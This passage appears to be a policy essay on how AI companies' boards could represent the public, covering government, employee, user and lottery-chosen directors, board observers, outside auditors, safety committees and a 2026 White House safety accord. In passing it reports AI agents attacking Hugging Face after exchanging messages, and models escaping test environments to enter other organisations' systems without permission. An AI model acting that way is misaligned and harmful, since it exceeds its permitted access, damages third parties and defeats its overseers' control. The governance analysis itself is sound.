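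The best-known conflict of interest involved a Class C director, appointed by the Board of Governors to represent the public. Stephen Friedman chaired the board of the New York Reserve Bank in 2008 and was also a director and shareholder of Goldman Sachs. When Goldman became a bank holding company that September, he needed a waiver to keep both roles. He bought more Goldman stock while the request was pending. The Board of Governors granted the waiver in January 2009, and Friedman resigned in May, saying that critics had mischaracterized his service. Government appointment had not kept a public director free of ties to the industry, and the governors had chosen to tolerate those ties.

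#### The Federal Home Loan Banks

The Federal Home Loan Banks are regional cooperatives that lend money to their owners, mostly banks and other mortgage lenders. Until 2008 their federal regulator appointed some of the directors, including people from consumer and community groups. In the mid-2000s the regulator left many of those seats empty.

A 2008 law gave member lenders the power to choose each Home Loan Bank's "public interest directors". Each bank must still have at least two, with more than four years of experience representing consumers or communities. The bank's board nominates them after consulting an advisory council on affordable housing, and then the member lenders vote. These directors probably know what tenants and borrowers need, but tenants and borrowers can't elect or dismiss them.

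#### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, had private shareholders and a public mission to support housing, which made them hybrids much like today's AI companies. Each had 18 directors. Shareholders elected 13, and the president of the United States appointed the other five for one-year terms. By law, these five had to include people from home building, mortgage lending and real estate, and someone with a background in consumer, community or low-income housing work. The industries that did business with the two companies therefore had more guaranteed seats than the public did.

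In 2003 Freddie Mac admitted that it had understated its past profits by about $5 billion, partly to make its earnings look steadier. In a review that year, its regulator criticized the whole board as too passive. The regulator also found that the president's appointees served little more than a year on average, too briefly to play a meaningful role.

The Bush administration thought presidential appointments to the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made little sense when all the directors owed their duty to shareholders. It stopped making them in 2004, and Congress abolished the seats in 2008, shortly before the government took control of both companies.

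These directors had a powerful sponsor, but after appointing them it gave them no clear instructions, no staff and no time to learn the business. A president could have supplied all three.

### Government directors at AI companies

McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators could insist on government-appointed directors or observers at AI companies. The state is ultimately responsible for protecting the public, so it has a better claim than most to choose the public's representatives. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would give the state "one or a few seats" but never a majority. They compare this with a proposal to give bank regulators a "golden share," a single share with special powers, in banks whose failure could endanger the financial system.

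Government directors would inform the government as well as the board. In the months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a government director could have asked about the warning signs and alerted officials. California's attorney general had to subpoena information after the attack and still got little.

The Nation's *To Guarantee Corporate Responsibility, Open the Boardroom Door* proposes that the SEC license public directors after a difficult exam, assign one to each large company, and move them to another company after three years. They would have to tell regulators about likely lawbreaking or a serious risk of substantial harm to the public. The proposal relies heavily on what these directors would see at board meetings, so it would have worked only if somebody had told the board about the warnings. A tax of perhaps 0.1 percent of companies' revenue would pay for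 the directors. Based on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone would owe about $68 million a year, enough to hire many technical experts.

Rotation would make it harder for executives to befriend public directors or offer them future jobs. But three years is a short time to learn how a company tests its models, and directors would be most useful just before they left.

#### Whether a government director can serve two masters

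The law firm Young Conaway (2017) calls the position of a government director impossible. The law requires these directors to increase shareholders' wealth, while the officials who appointed them expect political results. The other shareholders could sue a director who puts those results first.

This problem is less severe at a hybrid AI company. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety issues, so investors would have little basis to sue a government appointee for voting to delay a dangerous model. Courts have also given directors of ordinary companies some leeway. The law firm Honigman concludes that the business judgment rule often protects directors who promote one stockholder's interest, except in cases of true self-dealing.

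The more serious conflict at an AI company is between the public and the government. Gelter and Helleringer, two law professors, cite behavioral research suggesting that directors tend to favor whoever appointed them, whatever their legal duties. Proposals to give public-interest directors a constituency rely on this tendency, but it also means that a director appointed by the Pentagon would probably favor the Pentagon over the public.

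If the federal government had held a seat on Anthropic's board when the company resisted the Department of Defense's demands in February 2026, the government's director could have heard the other directors discuss how far the company would go in resisting. They might have met without that person, but then the government would have learned little about other important matters.

A bipartisan commission could make the appointments instead, for fixed terms that outlast a president's. This would reduce political pressure but make it harder to remove a bad director. The public might not see even a well-behaved government as its representative. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites a survey in which more than 80 percent of Americans said that elected officials don't care what people like them think. And if an American agency chooses the director,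 people in other countries have no say, although the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic include them.

### Employee directors and the German evidence

Germany offers the best evidence on boards that include people whom shareholders did not choose. At companies with 500 to 2,000 workers, employees elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. At larger companies they elect half, but the chair, normally a shareholder representative, can break a tie.

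Companies with employee directors differ in size and age from those without them, so it is hard to learn much by comparing the two groups. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, avoids this problem by using a change in German law. Before August 1994, German stock corporations had to give employees a third of board seats even if they had fewer than 500 workers. A reform removed this rule for small companies created after that date, but older ones had to keep their employee directors. The paper compares companies founded shortly before the reform with those founded shortly after it. It also checks whether the same gap appears among limited liability companies of the same ages, which the reform did not affect.

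Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found that companies with employee directors built up more capital, such as buildings and machines, and outsourced less of their work. They found no clear effect on profits or on the cost of borrowing. Economists had often predicted that employee directors would scare off investment, since workers could use their seats to demand a larger share of the returns, but employees did not gain a larger share of the company's profits through their pay.

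This is strong evidence against Blumberg's fear that divided boards would paralyze companies, at least when one side has only a third of the seats. But if workers with a third of the seats couldn't raise their own pay, a director for humanity with one seat may not get much either. Some employee directors may have preferred secure jobs to higher wages, however, so the pay result does not prove that they were powerless.

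The study also provides little information about protecting outsiders. More capital may mean new machines at a German manufacturer, but it would mean more chips at an AI company. A director elected by OpenAI's staff might have warned the board in 2023 that employees would rebel, but would probably have voted to keep Altman.

### Safety organizations and users

McDonnell and Rozenshtein also raise the possibility of AI safety organizations appointing some directors. These organizations could give a director a clear mandate, and their researchers could explain what a worrying test result meant. The organizations could also publicly defend a director who lost a vote, which nobody did effectively for OpenAI's board.

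The difficulty is deciding which organizations qualify. If the company picks them, it can choose friendly ones. If a regulator picks them, the government regains much of its control over the seat. The organizations may also depend on the industry for money. A safety group hoping for some of the stock that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away would have a reason to keep the founders happy.

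Even fully independent groups would represent people who already care a great deal about AI risk, and might not speak for patients who want new drugs sooner.

Users are a much larger group. Credit unions already let their members elect directors, usually with one vote each. An AI company could let its account holders do the same, although it would have to stop people from voting through multiple accounts, either themselves or with AI agents.

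Facebook's experience suggests that few users would vote. In 2009 the company began letting users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30 percent of users took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 88 percent of voters opposed the company's plans, which included ending the voting system. Only about 670,000 of its roughly one billion users had voted, so Facebook went ahead. Low turnout would also let a small organized group, or the company itself, decide an election. People who never use the product but could be harmed by it would have no vote.

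### Directors or electors chosen by lot

Choosing citizens at random avoids campaigns, donors and parties. It also removes the incentive to please whoever controls the next election, since members drawn by lot normally serve only one term.

A single director chosen this way would represent the public poorly, because the director's view would depend too much on luck. Suppose 60 percent of the public would want to delay the biology model after hearing the evidence. One randomly chosen director would have a 60 percent chance of agreeing with that majority. A randomly chosen panel of 11 people, deciding by majority vote, would have about a 75 percent chance, and a panel of 101 about a 98 percent chance.

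A panel would also know more than any one member. Packin and Alon-Beck (2026), in *The Impact Observer*, draw on the political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument that large groups can combine scattered knowledge and reduce the influence of individual errors. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 randomly chosen members and a judge as chair. It recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum.

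A panel of a hundred citizens could elect and remove a few directors, though it would be too large to serve as the board itself. It might meet twice a year, hear from the directors and their critics, and decide who should continue. Regular meetings would give the directors a rough mandate and a group to answer to.

The people who organize the panel would have considerable power over it. In 2018 Ireland's assembly had to drop seven members because a recruiter had found them through personal contacts instead of at random. Organizers also choose the experts who brief the members, and most members would arrive knowing little about AI. Members drawn from one country would have the same trouble representing humanity as a government appointee would.

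### Seats without votes and secrets in the boardroom

Companies might accept an outsider more readily if that person could not vote. Packin and Alon-Beck propose "impact observers," who would attend board meetings, receive the same papers as directors, and warn the board when the company drifted from its mission. Observers would usually lack a director's legal duties, which might leave them freer to ask awkward questions.

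In a survey of venture capital funds from late 2023, 82 percent already used board observers, as did every fund with more than $500 million. Packin and Alon-Beck also asked about a dozen lawyers and investors about impact observers. Most thought these observers would notice a company drifting from its mission sooner than its directors would, but a few expected "green window-dressing." The sample was small and self-selected, and the respondents were only predicting what observers would do.

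Venture funds use observers mainly to get information, which they can act on in other ways, such as refusing to invest again. A public-interest observer has no such power, and a company that appoints its own observer by contract may be able to let the contract lapse. The observer's lack of a vote would matter much less if the government appointed the observer and could halt a release. There is some precedent for this. When the 3D-printing company Nano Dimension agreed to buy its rival Desktop Metal, a draft national security agreement with the US government included a nonvoting board observer.

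Any outsider in the boardroom also makes secrets harder to keep. An observer who attended meetings at two competing AI companies could reveal one company's plans to the other. In January 2025, federal antitrust officials told the court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that companies cannot use observers to evade the ban on sharing directors with a competitor.

The Nation's proposal would forbid public directors to disclose confidential information except as part of their legal duties. The rule makes sense for business plans, but it could stop directors from explaining a disagreement to the people who are supposed to support them. Some secrecy about dangerous models is unavoidable, since publishing the details of a pathogen test might help an attacker. A small group of officials or researchers with security clearances could see those details, but a panel of 101 ordinary citizens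 probably could not.

### Which bodies could act as a real constituency

The table assumes that each body both chooses and can remove its director. An arrangement without the power of removal would be weaker.

| Who chooses | Mandate | Information and help | Support in a conflict | Likely form of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Clear if a law defines it | Strong, if an expert agency briefs the director | Strong: it can regulate the company | Officials pursue political or military aims |
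| Safety organizations | Clear but narrow | Strong on technical risks | Public criticism | Donors or the company influence the groups |
| Employees | Fairly clear | First-hand | Strong: they can resign | Stock gives them an interest in growth |
| Users | Vague | Weak | They can leave for a competitor | A small group wins on low turnout |
| Citizens drawn by lot | Clear after they deliberate | Depends on who briefs them | Moral authority, but little else | Organizers pick the experts or the members |

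Of the bodies discussed here, only employees and governments could readily supply all four things a constituency provides. Employees might protect the public when they happened to agree with it, but an employee director's job would be to represent the staff.

A government director could have a real constituency if an agency with technical staff gave the director clear instructions and stayed in regular contact. The appointees at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show how easily a government can fail to do this. A president or agency can lose interest and leave the seat empty, or can use the seat to control the company.

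The main weakness of safety organizations and citizens' panels is that they can give a director little support, because neither can do much to a company that ignores them. A law could give them more power, for example by letting their director delay a release for 30 days while a regulator examined it. The public-interest directors of the Federal Home Loan Banks come closest to representing the public in name only. The law requires them to understand the public's concerns, but the lenders decide whether they keep their seats.

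Hybrid AI companies could try some of this without waiting for a law. Anthropic's trustees, for instance, could promise to let a citizens' panel choose who fills an empty seat and decide each year whether that trustee should stay. The panel's trustee would have one vote in five, and the other four trustees could break the promise at any time.

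## Proposals to strengthen enforcement, disclosure and the directors' own resources

A promise that four trustees can break at any time offers little protection unless someone can enforce it. Several proposals would leave how directors are chosen unchanged but let more people sue, make companies publish more, or give the directors their own money and staff.

### Giving outsiders a way to enforce the mission

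A legislature could let outside groups sue over a hybrid company's mission, a right that Delaware now reserves for stockholders. It might license a few organizations that know the subject, such as a public health association or a consumer group. These groups would have to pay their own lawyers unless the law made a losing company pay their fees.

Such lawsuits would go badly if judges had to decide what benefits humanity. One licensed group might sue to delay a medical model while another sued to speed it up. Judges are better at deciding whether a company followed a procedure, such as showing its safety committee the test results before a release. Limiting outside groups to procedural claims would keep most arguments about policy out of court. But a board could still read alarming results and release the model anyway without breaking the law.

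A public official could do the same job. California can already enforce OpenAI's commitments and hire experts at the OpenAI Foundation's expense. If those experts could also test models, the state could investigate safety without spending much of its own money. An elected official might still be reluctant to confront a large local employer.

Weiss describes an approach that needs no new law. Section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation law, which dates from 2024, lets a company give stockholders contractual power over its board's decisions. A company could use such a contract to give safety-minded stockholders a veto over decisions that strongly affect safety. For instance, it could sell one share to a university and promise not to release any model that failed an agreed biology test unless the university consented. The university could sue if the company broke that promise, even if it owned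 only one share. But the university would lose almost no money from the breach, so the contract would help only if a judge could order the company to withdraw the model instead of paying damages.

Other stockholders might sue to undo the contract, arguing that the board gave away powers it needed to protect their investment. They might also argue that the board has a duty to break the contract whenever damages would cost less than keeping it (an "efficient breach"). Weiss expects such claims to fail, because judges rarely second-guess decisions like these, but found no court ruling on the point.

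A bigger problem is that the company chooses who gets the veto. It would probably pick a friendly university unless an official with power over the company, such as an attorney general reviewing a restructuring, insisted on a tougher one.

### Specific goals in place of "benefit humanity"

A judge or an auditor can check a specific promise much more easily than a promise to benefit humanity. Suppose the company in the earlier example promises not to release its biology model until fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to get past its safeguards succeed. Outside testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to be 95 percent confident the company had met this goal. The company would pay for the tests and lose revenue while it waited.

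Meeting the goal might not make the model safe. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The company could tighten the goal to one in a million, but the testers would then need about three million attempts to check it. These figures also assume that the testers' attempts resemble those of a real attacker, who may try something that none of the testers thought of.

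Specific goals also need protection from the company that sets them. Anthropic dropped its fairly specific promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. A promise written into a charter or an agreement with a state would be harder to drop, even if it turned out to be badly chosen. A goal written for chatbots in 2023 might have been irrelevant to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. An independent committee could update the goals every year and publish its reasons, though its members would then have to decide what the mission requires.

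### Publishing reports, rules and votes

Public benefit reports cost little to produce, but a company that chooses its own measures can make its performance look good in almost any year. Lawmakers could instead require each report to state certain facts, such as which models the company released or delayed, how often its tests went wrong, and whether any director objected. The company would pay for the report, and its lawyers would probably keep it as vague as the law allowed.

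Incident reports would also need common definitions. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. According to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. These numbers don't show which company is safer, because the two may have counted different things, and a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them. Regulators could reduce the temptation to stop looking by punishing companies for hiding incidents, not for reporting them.

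Publishing trust agreements would cost almost nothing. Outsiders spent years guessing whether stockholders could override Anthropic's trust. Much of what they now know comes from the prospectus the company had to file to sell shares to the public. An unlisted company with a similar trust could still keep the trust's terms secret. A disclosure rule would also need to cover side agreements with investors, or companies could move the important terms into those agreements.

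A company could also publish how each director voted on a major release, with the reasons and any dissent. It could wait six months before publishing and leave out technical details that would help an attacker. OpenAI's directors might have found more allies in November 2023 if the public had already known about their earlier disagreements with Altman. Published votes would also reveal some of the successes that outsiders never hear about. But directors who know the public will read their dissents may settle their differences by phone and then vote unanimously. Publishing the safety team's written recommendation beside the vote would make those differences harder to hide.

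### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Mascellino, each company should set up four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they follow people's intentions, both in training and in use
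- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that hears from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The accord set no dates, but on December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

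| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

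None of this is legally binding. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The last commitment is weak even as a promise, because the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and hold its committee meeting a month later, before the auditor had found anything.

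The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the accord's four layers sends their findings to the government or the public. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). But Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so a director who embarrassed him could lose the next board election.

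The hybrid companies should be better at protecting such a director, although their structures complicate reporting. At Anthropic, someone would have to pass the auditor's findings to the trustees, who don't sit on the board. At OpenAI, the committee that can halt a release belongs to the Foundation. If the auditor reported only to a committee of the operating company's board, the people with the most power to act might hear about a problem late.

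#### Who audits the auditors

The accord does not define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A company might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the auditor never examines the main danger. Customers could then mistake a clean report for an endorsement of the whole system.

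Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose business ties, publish their methods and have their work independently reviewed. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so stricter rules could bring it more business and keep out cheaper competitors. The criticism is still sound, because without such rules companies may prefer the least demanding auditor.

The companies also pay their auditors, who may hope to be hired again the following year. This is another case of resource dependence that better qualifications would not remove. A company's public-interest directors could choose the auditor themselves, or all six compancould pay into a fund for auditors assigned by an independent body. The auditor would then have less reason to please the executives whose work it checked.

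### A safety committee on the board

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, proposed that state law require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. They took the idea from the audit committee, a group of directors at a listed company who oversee its accounts, approve the auditors' work and handle complaints about accounting.

The AI Safety Committee would have three members, all independent directors with expertise in AI safety from universities, AI laboratories or other companies. They would keep up with the risks and benefits of the company's technology, using staff and outside experts. They would also recommend safety rules to the full board, require regular audits, and set up a way to hold managers to the rules. The startup would pay for this work. Fan and Nguyen concede that young companies need almost all their money to build models, but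 think the danger justifies the expense.

The members of this committee would know far more than a typical outside director, but they would still serve the shareholders. Fan and Nguyen want to replace experimental structures with an ordinary board that makes safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders." In the biology example, three experts might agree that the tests were alarming and recommend a delay, but the rest of the board could reject their advice, and investors could replace them at the next election. OpenAI's safety committee is stronger because it can stop a release by itself.

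Fan and Nguyen think the departure of several OpenAI safety researchers in 2024 suggests that control by a nonprofit doesn't work. But those researchers might also have left an ordinary company whose board ignored its safety committee.

Finding enough independent experts would also be difficult. Fan and Nguyen suggest listing candidates on the website of the National Venture Capital Association, a trade group for startup investors, partly because everyone in that world knows everyone else. Candidates would be easy to find, but many would have friends or future employers among the companies they were supposed to oversee.

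The accord extends a similar idea to Google and Meta, which a law for startups would not cover, but Mascellino's summary of it does not mention a requirement that committee members understand AI. A startup could also avoid one state's rule by incorporating in another, so the proposal would work best if Congress or many states adopted it.

### Ethics boards outside the company

Before the crisis at OpenAI in late 2023, some researchers had more hope for separate ethics boards. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, compared boards made up of a company's employees with boards that are separate legal entities. Employees can more easily learn what is happening, but managers can disband their board and may punish members who give unwelcome advice. An outside board is more independent, and a contract can make its decisions binding. But the board can't physically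 stop the company from ignoring a decision, and the company would at worst be liable for breach of contract.

The early record was discouraging. Google closed its outside advisory council a week after announcing it in 2019, following protests over some of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for about three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned. Their resignations drew attention but ended whatever influence they still had.

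Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram. The board's record is weak evidence that a company would obey an outside body on a major release, because restoring a deleted post costs Meta very little, while delaying a major AI model by six months could cost billions of dollars.

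| | Fan and Nguyen's committee | External ethics board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | State corporate law | A contract with the company |
| Members | Three independent directors, all AI safety experts | Often 10 to 20 people with varied expertise |
| Who chooses them | Whoever elects the company's board | Usually the company at first, then often the ethics board itself |
| Information | What directors can see | What the company and its employees share |
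| Power | Recommendations to the full board | Advice, or binding decisions if the contract allows them |
| Likely way to fail | Members defer to the investors who elect them | The company ignores the board or stops funding it |

Schuett and colleagues suggest that an outside ethics board might appoint one or more of a company's directors. The ethics board could then explain its concerns to people with a vote, and those directors could ask it for advice. However, the company would still have considerable indirect influence over who became a director if it had chosen the ethics board's first members.

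### Money, staff and access for the directors

Public-interest directors need time and help to question what executives tell them. Axon paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting, and the board had only two official meetings a year. Meta's Oversight Board had an annual budget of $20 million, which Meta paid through a trust several years in advance. Advance payment prevents a company from cutting the budget right after an unwelcome decision, though the board may come under pressure again when the money is about to run out.

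Leading AI companies could easily afford this. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in more than $20 million every three hours on average. Its trustees could use such a budget to hire their own engineers and biologists. If the company's testers disagreed about the biology model, the trustees' staff could repeat the disputed experiment before anyone voted.

The staff would also need access to the company's safety teams. Schuett and colleagues propose that members of an ethics board sit in on research teams' meetings. If the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee had sent an adviser to the right meeting in May 2026, it might have learned that the agents were exchanging messages, weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The adviser might still have understood the warning no better than OpenAI's own staff did.

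An adviser who spends every day with a research team may start to think like its members. The company's own testers may also become less careful if they expect the directors' staff to catch their mistakes. Schuett and colleagues recommend checking several sources of information against one another, since executives may be too positive and whistleblowers too negative. A company can also follow the rules on access while hiding a problem in a very long document or sending the document the night before a meeting.

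Employees could warn directors about problems that executives hadn't reported. Sutskever and Murati did this at OpenAI in 2023, but both were senior enough to reach the board directly. A junior engineer needs a channel that managers can't monitor, and some protection against dismissal. Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board could offer this if employees trusted it and at least one member had experience with whistleblowers. They also warn that a badly run channel could make things worse. In a team of four, for instance, a manager may easily guess who complained.

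### Limits on overlapping seats, stock and reappointment

More staff would not help directors who had little desire to disagree with the company. The OpenAI Foundation could reduce the overlap between its board and the operating company's. If it followed the example of the most profitable Danish companies, no more than two of its 11 directors would sit on both boards, instead of nine. The Foundation would lose some inside knowledge, but more of its directors could attend the company's meetings as nonvoting observers, as Christiano already does.

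Lawmakers or companies could bar public-interest directors from owning the company's stock and pay them a fixed salary. The ban would need to last for a few years after they left the role. Otherwise a trustee could take a job at the company, as Cuéllar did when he moved from Anthropic's trust to its management, and then receive stock. Such rules would cost the company little, but they would exclude some of the best-informed candidates, because many AI experts have worked for these companies or hope to.

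Job security also matters. Schuett and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to remove members of an ethics board because of their decisions. At Anthropic, replacing the trustees' yearly renewals with a single term of, say, six years would let a trustee displease the other trustees without risking the seat. The trust would then need another way to remove a trustee for serious misconduct.

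### Rewarding or requiring stronger governance

McDonnell and Rozenshtein would use regulation to encourage better internal governance. If the law required safety tests, a company with strong governance might get more freedom to design its own tests or face less frequent inspections. The government could favor such companies when awarding contracts. A nongovernmental organization could also own useful patents and trade secrets and share them only with companies that met its standards.

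Rewarding companies that appoint public-interest directors with lighter inspection is risky. Suppose government inspectors would normally catch 80 percent of dangerous releases. If they inspected these companies half as much, they might catch only 40 percent. The directors would then have to catch two-thirds of the releases the inspectors missed to bring the total back to 80 percent. That would be harder if the directors and inspectors relied on the same company reports, because both would tend to miss the same problems.

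A preference in government contracts would not reduce inspection, but officials could use it for other purposes. If the Department of Defense decided which companies deserved the preference, it might favor those that gave in to demands like the ones Anthropic resisted.

A federal charter would go further by requiring a company to get a federal regulator's permission to develop AI at all. The regulator could set rules for the company's board, monitor the company, and revoke its charter if the company behaved dangerously. McDonnell and Rozenshtein stress that chartered companies would still have to obey ordinary safety regulation. The charter requirement would stop American rivals from gaining an advantage by having less careful boards, but a company could still move abroad.

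The threat to revoke a charter might also become less credible as more people came to depend on AI. A regulator would hesitate to close a company whose models ran in thousands of hospitals and offices. Smaller penalties, such as a three-month ban on training larger models, would be easier to use.

#### Looking at actual power

All these rewards require regulators to identify strong governance. Weiss sees no reliable reason to assume that a company with a special structure serves the public better than an ordinary one. He advises regulators to find out who really controls the specially structured company's decisions and who receives its money.

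A regulator who looked only at legal documents would give lighter treatment to an AI company where a trust elects most of the board than to one with an ordinary board. But the first company's directors might find it much harder to delay a release if the company would run out of money in four months without a new model, while the second had several years of cash and a chief executive who had already canceled a profitable product over safety concerns.

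Weiss thinks public-interest directors are more likely to succeed when the company doesn't depend heavily on particular investors or suppliers, when the directors are unusually competent, and when outsiders can understand the technology. The last condition is hard to meet at a company training new kinds of models, but easier for policy questions, such as whether to sell a well-understood model to the police.

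This advice is more useful for preventing mistakes than for writing simple rules. A regulator can quickly check whether a company has a safety committee, but would need supply contracts, loan agreements and interviews to learn whether the committee could realistically say no. The answer might change with the next funding round. Regulators could use formal requirements as a minimum and study actual power only at the few companies building the most capable models.

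### Whether these reforms would drive away investors

Weiss worries that unusual structures make it harder to raise money and hire people. Venture investors usually want some say over when the founders sell the company, and they might pay less for each share if a public-interest director could block a sale. Founders might work less hard if outsiders could replace them over a debatable question of ethics.

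A startup less famous than Anthropic, which has raised enormous sums, might not get any money on these terms. Weiss expected famous startups to be exceptions. Investors will accept strange terms to get into a company with celebrated founders, and Weiss compares the early OpenAI with the American basketball team at the 1992 Olympics. As OpenAI needed more money, its investors gained bargaining power and pushed for a more conventional structure.

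The objection is a good reason not to impose the full set of reforms on every startup. It is a weaker argument against rules for the few companies that can afford to train the most capable models, especially if all of them face the same rules. An investor who disliked safety committees would then have few other leading AI companies to choose from.

### Competitors, and the risk of waiting too long for regulation

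McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that a careful company does little good if its rivals race ahead and one of them causes a catastrophe. Even engineers who worry about AI may leave for a rival that has the most advanced systems, so a cautious company may have to imitate its rivals to survive.

This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary reform by one company, but it supports rules that bind the whole industry. The accord is a partial step toward such rules because six competitors signed it together. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign, and any of the six could stop complying if a competitor gained an advantage.

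McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the greatest risk may be that unusual boards give regulators a false sense of security. The accord could have the same effect. Officials might see six safety teams, six auditors and six board committees and decide to delay legislation before any auditor has shown that it can make a company change its plans. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and its text leaves open the possibility that the measures will later become law.

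If lawmakers relax some rules for companies with such boards, they could let the exemption expire after two years. To renew it, each company would have to show what its directors and auditors had changed. This might delay useful products, a drawback that McDonnell and Rozenshtein take seriously but accept in order to reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster.
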